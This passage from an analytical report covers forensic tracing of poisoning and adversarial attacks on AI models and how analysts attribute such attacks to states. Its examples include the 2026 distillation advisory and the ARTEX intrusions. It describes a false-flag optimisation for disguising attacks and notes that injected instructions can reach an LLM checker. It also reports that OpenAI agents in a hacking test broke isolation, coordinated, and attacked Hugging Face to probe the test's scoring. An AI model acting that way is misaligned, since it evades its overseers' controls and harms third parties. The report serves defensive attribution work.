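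Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues' *Poison Forensics* (2022) starts from one observed failure, such as a lorry with a checked tarpaulin that the detector missed. The method sorts the training examples into groups by how each one affects the model's parameters. It then removes one group's influence from the model, using a shortcut to avoid retraining from scratch. If the failure is still there, that group did not cause it and is discarded. The method divides the remaining examples into new groups and repeats these steps until only those responsible for the failure are left.

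They tested this on six kinds of poisoning, in models that recognise images or malware. At least 98.4% of the examples the method picked out were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of all the poisoned examples. If it worked equally well on the drone's 5 million frames, it would find about 242 of the 250 that the bribed labeller mislabelled, along with about 4 correctly labelled ones. This is optimistic, because a small amount of poison is harder to find in a very large training set.

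The result becomes useful when investigators combine it with the supplier's records. Suppose 100 people each labelled an equal share of the frames, and 240 of the 246 suspicious frames were labelled from one account. Chance could not plausibly explain that, and the supplier would know whose computer to examine. The labeller might still be innocent, because someone else could have used the account.

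Shan and colleagues also tested their method against four techniques meant to defeat it, and it still worked. However, the method needs the complete training set, which rules out most rented chatbots. It also needs at least one example of the failure, so it cannot trace a backdoor that has never been triggered.

### Tracing attacks on language models

Tool attribution differs for language models because text, unlike the brightness of a pixel, cannot vary in tiny steps. An attacker has to replace whole words or parts of words, and the result is often visible. Greedy coordinate gradient, a well-known automatic search method, tends to produce strings of unrelated fragments that no person would write. Other tools use a second language model to write the attack, which produces fluent text. An investigator can often tell the two kinds of attack apart by reading them, but fluent text could equally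 come from a person.

Research since 2025 has paid more attention to which text caused a bad answer. Removing one document at a time, as in the example of the ship's manifest, becomes slow as the number of documents grows. Testing 500 documents 20 times each would take 10,000 runs. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) speeds up the search by scoring groups of passages and concentrating on those that contribute most to the answer. Its listed uses include investigating prompt injection.

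Removing documents one at a time also fails if the attacker has repeated the same lie. If three planted reports all state that a bridge has been destroyed, the chatbot will still repeat the claim when only one of them is removed. The investigator must first suspect that the reports are connected, then remove them together.

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) deals with chatbots that consult a collection of documents. Its method, RAGForensics, retrieves the documents most relevant to the bad answer and asks a language model whether each one looks responsible. It removes the suspect documents and repeats the search. The command post could use something similar on its own files without help from the chatbot's developer. One weakness is that the language model doing the checking also reads the attacker's text, which may contain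 instructions meant for it.

Both methods find a document but don't identify the software that produced it, so they are more like locating the recovered panel than working out how someone designed it.

### Unknown tools and deliberate disguise

The image classifiers of Dotter and colleagues could only choose from a list of known attacks, so they would label a picture made with a new algorithm as one of those attacks, possibly with high confidence. The team recommended adding an "unknown" answer in later work. A laboratory working for an army needs that answer more than most, because a state attacker is particularly likely to have private tools. The laboratory also has to test how often its classifier correctly answers "unknown", using attacks withheld from the training set.

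An attacker can also compute a perturbation on several source models by adding their losses. This is common practice because a pattern that fools four source models is more likely to fool a fifth model. Dotter and colleagues expected their method to fail on such attacks because the image would contain traces of all the sources. The most promising attack on a detector that the attacker has never seen is therefore also one of the hardest to trace.

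An attacker who obtains a copy of the attribution classifier can go further and plant a false flag. Instead of only maximising the loss L of the deployed model, the attacker maximises

L(x', y) − λ × C(x', t)

C is the attribution classifier's loss when t, the tool the attacker wants investigators to find, is treated as the right answer. The number λ sets how much effort goes into the disguise. A perturbation that makes L large and C small fools the detector and carries the signature of t. A laboratory can make this harder by using several classifiers that work differently and keeping them secret, though disguises may transfer between classifiers just as attacks transfer between detectors. Often the attacker can use a rival's favourite tool instead.

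More samples help only if the classifier chooses the correct label more often than any other label. For attacks on VGG16 in the MITRE study, it recognised 30% of C&W pictures. It attributed the other 70% to the two remaining algorithms, so at least one of them received 35% or more. A laboratory that collected 100 such pictures and took the most common label would name the wrong algorithm, and would be more confident in that answer because it had so many pictures. It can avoid this by publishing the error rate for each algorithm and taking those rates into account. Dotter and colleagues also had thousands of altered pictures for training, and noted that a real attacker might use only one.

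The physical world removes much of the detail on which all these methods depend. In the decal experiment described earlier, each pixel of the camera averaged about 50 printed dots. If an attacker raised and lowered those dots by 2 steps of brightness at random, the average would typically move by only

2 / √50 ≈ 0.28

of a step, which disappears when the camera rounds to whole numbers. Real panels use much stronger colours, so their larger shapes do survive, but the fine structure that separates PGD from C&W may not. Video compression discards fine detail as well. The drone should therefore store some uncompressed frames whenever a detection weakens or vanishes, and a patrol that finds a panel should bring the whole panel back instead of a photograph.

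## Naming the state behind an attack

Even if the patrol brings back the whole panel and the laboratory concludes that somebody computed its pattern with PGD on a particular network, several armies and many students could have done that. To name a government, analysts have to combine the laboratory's result with other evidence, most of which has nothing to do with machine learning.

### The kinds of evidence

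A tool helps identify the state behind an attack only if few others have it. If the panel shares a rare feature with the earlier work of a group that analysts have already connected with a government, they can suspect that the same government is connected with the panel.

Infrastructure means the servers, accounts, network addresses and payment cards that the attacker used, or, for a printed panel, the print shop and whoever delivered it. Network addresses are easy to find but unreliable. Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026) reports a warning from CISA and its foreign partners that Chinese state groups work through hijacked home and small-office devices. One such network, Raptor Train, infected more than 200,000 devices. If the drone supplier's stolen files went to a router in somebody's flat, the router's owner is probably another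 victim, and investigators still have to work out who controls the network.

An intruder who works from nine to six in one time zone and stops on a particular country's national holidays may be based in that country. But several countries share each time zone, and a careful intelligence service can change its shifts. AI agents weaken this clue further because they can attack around the clock. The order of events is harder to disguise. If panels tailored to the detector appear three weeks after a theft at the supplier, the thief and the panel makers are probably connected.

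Motive narrows the list of suspects but usually leaves several. The enemy, the enemy's ally and a manufacturer selling a rival detector might all want the attacked detector to fail.

Attributing an attack to a state depends on evidence of orders, payments and supervision, which rarely leave traces on the victim's side. This evidence usually comes from intercepted messages, informants or access to the attacker's own computers. A single intercepted order, if genuine, can outweigh all the other evidence, but outsiders cannot check it, and the adversary may have meant it to be intercepted.

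Analysts also have to agree on which group they are discussing. CISA (2025) and its partners published an advisory on Chinese intrusions into telecommunications networks. The activity overlapped with groups that security companies call Salt Typhoon, OPERATOR PANDA, RedMike, UNC5807 and GhostEmperor, but the agencies described the behaviour instead of using any of these names. Overlapping groups may not be identical, so evidence about RedMike does not automatically apply to Salt Typhoon.

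### Combining the evidence: an example with numbers

Let the analysts begin with a probability of 0.5 that state A was behind the panel, 0.3 that it was state B and 0.2 that it was anyone else. These invented figures reflect motive and past behaviour. Bayes' rule then gives the new probability for A after each piece of evidence, E:

P(A | E) = P(E | A) × P(A) / Σ P(E | S) × P(S)

The denominator sums over every suspect S. P(E | A) is the likelihood, the probability of finding this evidence if A was responsible.

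The first piece of evidence is that the panel's makers used a public toolkit. If every suspect had a 60% chance of choosing that toolkit, the probability for A stays at 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.5. This is true even if the laboratory identified the toolkit perfectly, because the evidence fits all suspects equally well.

The second piece of evidence is more informative. The army gave each copy of its detector a distinct mark, and the pattern carries the mark of a copy kept at a test site where the army once caught a spy working for A. The analysts put the likelihood of finding such a mark at 0.4 if A was responsible, 0.1 if B was, and 0.02 if anyone else was.

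| Suspect | Probability before | Likelihood of the trace | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.200 | 85% |
| State B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.030 | 13% |
| Anyone else | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 2% |

Then somebody points out that B also knows about the spy, and could have used a copy from that site so that A would take the blame. If this raises B's likelihood from 0.1 to 0.3, the probability for A becomes

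0.200 / (0.200 + 0.090 + 0.004) ≈ 0.68

A is still the leading suspect, and would remain more likely than not until B's likelihood passed about 0.65. But although the laboratory has found nothing new, the chance of accusing the wrong party has risen from 15% to 32%.

A lack of evidence can also change the probabilities. Suppose the army's intelligence service monitors A closely and had a 50% chance of overhearing something about the panels if A made them, but has heard nothing. It doesn't monitor the other suspects, so it was certain to hear nothing if one of them was responsible. The silence therefore halves A's product from 0.200 to 0.100 and lowers A's probability to about 52%.

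Analysts can also make the mistake of counting the same evidence twice. If two agencies each report the trace, and a third office treats their reports as independent, it multiplies by the likelihoods twice. With the original figures, the probability for A would rise to 96%. Sharing intelligence makes this mistake easier to make, because a report may pass through several people before it reaches someone who has already read it.

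The result also depends on the starting figures. An analyst who began with 0.2 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.5 for anyone else would reach only 67% for A after the trace, rather than 85%, even with the same likelihoods. Nobody can measure these numbers precisely, but writing them down lets the two analysts see that they disagree about A's past behaviour and not about the panel.

### Stating confidence

Analysts have to convey both how probable a conclusion is and how good the evidence for it is, and readers often confuse the two. Intelligence Community Directive 203, the standard for American intelligence analysis, defines "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80% and "very likely" as 80 to 95%. In the example, A was "very likely" responsible when the probability was 85% and "likely" responsible when it was 68%.

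A confidence level of high, moderate or low describes the quality of the sources and reasoning behind an estimate, not how probable the conclusion is. One can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. The analysts in the example should report low confidence in their 85% estimate, because it depends on one trace and on likelihoods they guessed.

Outsiders can learn little from a stated level of confidence if they can't see the evidence behind it. Anthropic had high confidence that the Chinese government backed GTG-1002, the group that used Claude to attack about 30 organisations in 2025. According to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*, independent agencies had not confirmed this when the company published its report. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned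 with risks from AI, praised the company's openness but asked how it had identified the attacker as Chinese-backed. Anthropic can see how its customers behave, which is good evidence of what the operators did, but showing that a government sponsored them requires further evidence.

### The distillation campaigns

The fullest public case involving attacks on AI models is an advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI published on 8 September 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of using millions of requests since at least late 2024 to extract billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but object to companies using it to train competing models without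 permission and in breach of the American developers' terms.

American laboratories had already made similar accusations. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities in more than 16 million exchanges, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these exchanges. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models and bypass its access restrictions. Google reported an attack on Gemini that involved 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare.

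Anthropic's totals imply about 670 exchanges per account (16,000,000 / 24,000). Spread over three months, that would be about seven a day, which an ordinary customer might send. A provider watching accounts one at a time could easily miss this activity, as in the simulation where Schwarzer and colleagues split an attack among 400 clients.

According to the agencies, the companies sent requests directly to the developers' own interfaces, through cloud providers or resellers that automatically obscure who the user is, and through "transfer stations", a grey market of intermediaries that gets round the ban on Chinese customers. If a provider blocked one route, the traffic switched automatically to another. To obtain a model's hidden reasoning, the operators asked it to imagine and narrate the thinking behind an answer it had already given (The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese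 AI firms*).

Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists warning signs that the agencies gave to providers, including accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that reach their maximum usage almost at once, and groups of accounts that act together. These signs can show that somebody is copying a model, but they fit a laboratory in any country. Other details in the advisory point more directly to a company. MiniMax allegedly tried to persuade Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that it was a MiniMax product. StepFun allegedly organised access around pools of employee accounts, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

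Some of the agencies' details are inconsistent. They write that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and R1 had come out at the start of that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. They also list GPT-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, although OpenAI lets anyone download that model. These problems don't undermine the main accusation, which several laboratories made independently from their own records, but they are reasons to be careful with the model-by-model lists.

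### What the agencies claimed about the Chinese government

The agencies accused six companies and wrote that the extraction took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". In this report's terms, that is operator attribution with a hedged statement about a state. A government can be aware of something it neither ordered nor paid for. If "likely" has its usual meaning in American intelligence, the agencies put the probability of awareness at only 55 to 80%.

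SecureWorld notes that the agencies presented no direct evidence of state direction and only inferred that the Chinese government was aware of the practice. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* goes further, describing the practice as "tacitly encouraged but not directed" by leaders in Beijing. Under the rules on state responsibility, awareness alone would not make a private company's conduct an act of the state.

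American agencies use stronger wording for stronger claims. The FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), the agencies' advisory on the telecommunications intrusions, attributes them to "state-sponsored" attackers. An October 2026 title in the NSA's *Cybersecurity Advisories & Guidance* refers to "Chinese Government-linked" attackers. The term for the six companies, "China-based", gives only their location. *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), from the FBI, NSA and Cyber National Mission Force, uses a vaguer adjective in its title, since "linked" could mean anything from a shared language to a chain of command.

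The companies have ties to the Chinese state. Just Security cites dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models, and American officials who said that DeepSeek had willingly supported military and intelligence work. These ties suggest who might benefit from a distilled model, but they don't show that an officer asked anyone to distil it.

The targets were also commercial models, and the agencies did not report an attack on a military one. The NSA's announcement, reproduced in Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, says the activity affects national security systems and users in the Department of War. That could be true indirectly, because a good copy could serve as a surrogate for the chatbots that the Pentagon rents. Still, the advisory adds very little evidence about state attacks on deployed military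 models.

### The replies and the response

China's foreign ministry urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" (AP's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). Its embassy in Washington called the claims a deliberate attack on the development of China's AI industry. None of the six companies immediately responded to requests for comment (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). The denials and the silence are weak evidence either way, because guilty and innocent parties respond alike. A detailed rebuttal with usage records would be stronger evidence of innocence, since a guilty company would find it hard to produce.

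The American response began before the advisory, in April 2026, when the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based groups of industrial-scale distillation and saying the government would share intelligence with AI companies (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*). The State Department then told diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. A commentary in Lawfare found these plans unimpressive.

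In September the agencies asked providers to monitor for the warning signs, share their findings with each other, and give suspected distillers subtly worse answers without telling them. Providers can do all of this without knowing whether Beijing was involved. They do need to identify the right customer before worsening the answers, and The Next Web objects that every false alarm leaves an innocent customer with worse service and no way to find out.

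Penalties were still only proposals. Members of Congress were considering measures against companies that copy American models. Just Security recommends starting with the Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations on it. To add a company, the government needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company is involved in activities against American interests. It doesn't have to prove that a foreign government gave orders. Z.AI has been on the list since January 2025, under its earlier name Zhipu, for helping to modernise China's armed forces. The agencies' finding may therefore be enough for export controls but fall well short of what a countermeasure against China would require.

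### ARTEX and the intrusions into American agencies

In early December 2026 the New York Times reported, citing American officials, that hackers linked to China were probably behind recent intrusions into government systems. According to Gulf News' *AI-powered cyberattacks suspected in breaches of CIA, FBI, and Agriculture systems*, the suspected targets included the FBI's National Crime Information Center and systems at the Agriculture Department. Intruders had also broken into an unclassified CIA system for analysing public information. The hackers allegedly used ARTEX, a program whose AI agents plan and carry out an intrusion once the operator sets a goal.

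Use of the ARTEX AI framework is poor evidence of who carried out an attack. Microsoft has seen Chinese groups, North Korean groups and criminals use it. A user called Autumn-27 published it as open-source software in July 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026), though TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using* puts its appearance a year earlier. The developer later shut the project down, but thousands of copies were already in circulation, according to TechRadar. By early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control consoles exposed on the internet, and the FBI thought the real number of installations was higher.

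The program's Chinese origin is also weak evidence of who was behind the attacks, because anyone can download it. ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, claimed ownership of the program in November and began selling a professional version, but Microsoft does not link the company to the attacks.

The FBI's alert about ARTEX, dated 13 November, did not connect the program with the breaches of government agencies or blame China for them. In late November TechRadar still described the intruders at the CIA and two other intelligence agencies as unidentified. The public case against China thus depends on unnamed officials, who may have secret evidence. Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex* reports that officials and specialists found so many simultaneous intrusions unusual. Investigators would still need to compare suspects, since a criminal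 group with the same software could also attack several targets at once. China denied involvement.

Microsoft had a better basis for an accusation in October, when it attributed a breach at ConnectWise, an IT services company, to a group it calls Storm-0940 and considers aligned with the Chinese state. Singh (2026), in *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally*, notes that Microsoft has tracked the group since 2021, so its view of who Storm-0940 works for must rest on more than ARTEX. ConnectWise's chief executive agreed with the attribution, but his company relied partly on Microsoft's analysis, so the two statements are not fully independent.

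The same investigation shows how analysts link separate incidents. Between 10 and 14 October, somebody tried common passwords on 327 accounts at eight organisations, and all of the more than 151,000 attempts failed. In a separate operation, the intruders used stolen ConnectWise credentials to reach the systems of ConnectWise's customers. Microsoft connected the two through shared technical indicators, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains*. Microsoft's publications about Storm-0940 do not establish that the group also broke into the American agencies.

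### Intrusions with no state behind them

Hugging Face is a website where developers share models, and the drone's supplier could well have downloaded its base model there. Attackers broke in between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own AI agents had probably carried it out during a test of their hacking skills.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its investigation in August. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from each other, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the test's scoring worked.

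No state was involved in this attack, though its scale, coordination and apparent motive would all have suggested one to an outside analyst. Seven hundred attackers worked together, more than the 100 people in an OC4 operation on RAND's scale and not far below the 1,000 in an OC5 one. A site that distributes models to developers around the world is also a plausible target for an intelligence service that wants to plant backdoors.

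OpenAI's agents were also behind an incident at the Medicare portal, a website of Australia's public health insurance scheme. Because the target belonged to a government, it would have been even more natural to suspect a foreign intelligence service. Analysts should therefore consider runaway software from the start, along with criminals, students and accidents, because if they consider only governments, they will always conclude that a government was responsible.

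### False flags, shared tools, proxies and political pressure

The best-known false flag in computer security is Olympic Destroyer, malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. One part of the file, a record of how the programmer built the software, matched earlier malware from a North Korean group. Researchers at Kaspersky then found that this record did not match the rest of the code, because somebody had copied it in. In 2020 American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

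The researchers caught the forgery by testing whether the evidence was internally consistent. Analysts can do the same with a panel. If its design files contain comments in A's language but the software that made them was set to B's, at least one of the two clues is misleading. Analysts should also give more weight to evidence that is hard to fake. Anyone can leave a foreign phrase in a file, but to plant the trace in the numerical example, B would first have to get hold of the marked copy, which might leave further evidence. If a false flag is possible, analysts should raise the rival's likelihood and recalculate rather than dismiss all the evidence.

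When attackers share tools, analysts have to examine the choices each user made. Microsoft found that attackers using ARTEX can change details such as network addresses, but that the program's rapid bursts of varied requests are harder to hide. Those bursts identify ARTEX but not its operator. The goal the operator set, the files the agents took and the other software on the same server are better evidence of who the operator was.

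A proxy can be a machine that relays traffic or an organisation that acts for someone else, and the two need different remedies. An investigator who sees only one company's logs cannot trace traffic past the relays. Anthropic found one network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated ones. To trace the traffic behind such a network, model developers, cloud providers and resellers have to compare registrations, payments and timing, as the three agencies recommended. SecureWorld notes that competing companies have no established way to do this, and that the agencies did not specify who would organise it or what legal protection participants would have.

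When an organisation may be acting on a state's behalf, analysts should report only the exact connection they have evidence for. Being based in a country, selling to its army, taking its government's money and following its government's orders are different relationships, and evidence that an organisation is based in a country does not show that it follows the government's orders.

Political pressure can distort a finding in either direction. The distillation advisory appeared weeks before a planned summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, and SecureWorld notes that it was part of a wider push on AI policy. Neither fact makes its contents false. After the December reports, Trump played down Chinese espionage, saying "We spy on China, they spy on us." An analyst might feel pushed towards an accusation in September and away from one in December. Agencies can protect the finding by having analysts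 record their probability estimate, their confidence and any dissent before ministers discuss what to do. Analysts should also be free to answer "unidentified" without seeming to have failed.

### Tests before accepting a finding

A commander or minister who receives a finding rarely has time to repeat the analysis. These questions take a few minutes, and the analysts should be able to answer all of them.

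1. Whom exactly does the finding accuse? "A company in A", "a company whose work A's government knew about" and "a company acting on A's orders" justify different responses.
2. Who is the second most likely culprit, and how probable is that? Analysts who can't name one have probably not compared suspects.
3. Does the list include criminals, accidents and AI agents that nobody sent?
4. Which single item matters most, and what remains without it? In the numerical example, removing the trace returns A to 50%.
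5. How many of the sources are independent? Two agencies that read the same intercept, or a victim that repeats its contractor's report, add little to the original.
6. What would it have cost a rival to fake the main evidence?
7. What should the analysts have seen if A was responsible, and did they see it?
8. Has someone with no stake in the conclusion tried to refute it?

The last test concerns the response. If acting against the right state brings a benefit g and acting against the wrong one causes a loss c, acting is worthwhile only when the probability exceeds

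c / (g + c)

Suppose the benefit is 4 in each case. A private warning to an ally might cause a loss of 1 if it proves wrong, so a probability above 20% is enough. A public accusation with a loss of 6 needs a probability above 60%, and a military strike with a loss of 76 needs one above 95%. Since A's probability is 68%, the government should warn its ally and could defend a public accusation, but it should not strike. If the analysts' likelihoods are mostly guesswork, it should also hold back the accusation, because a small change in one of them could bring A's probability below 60%.
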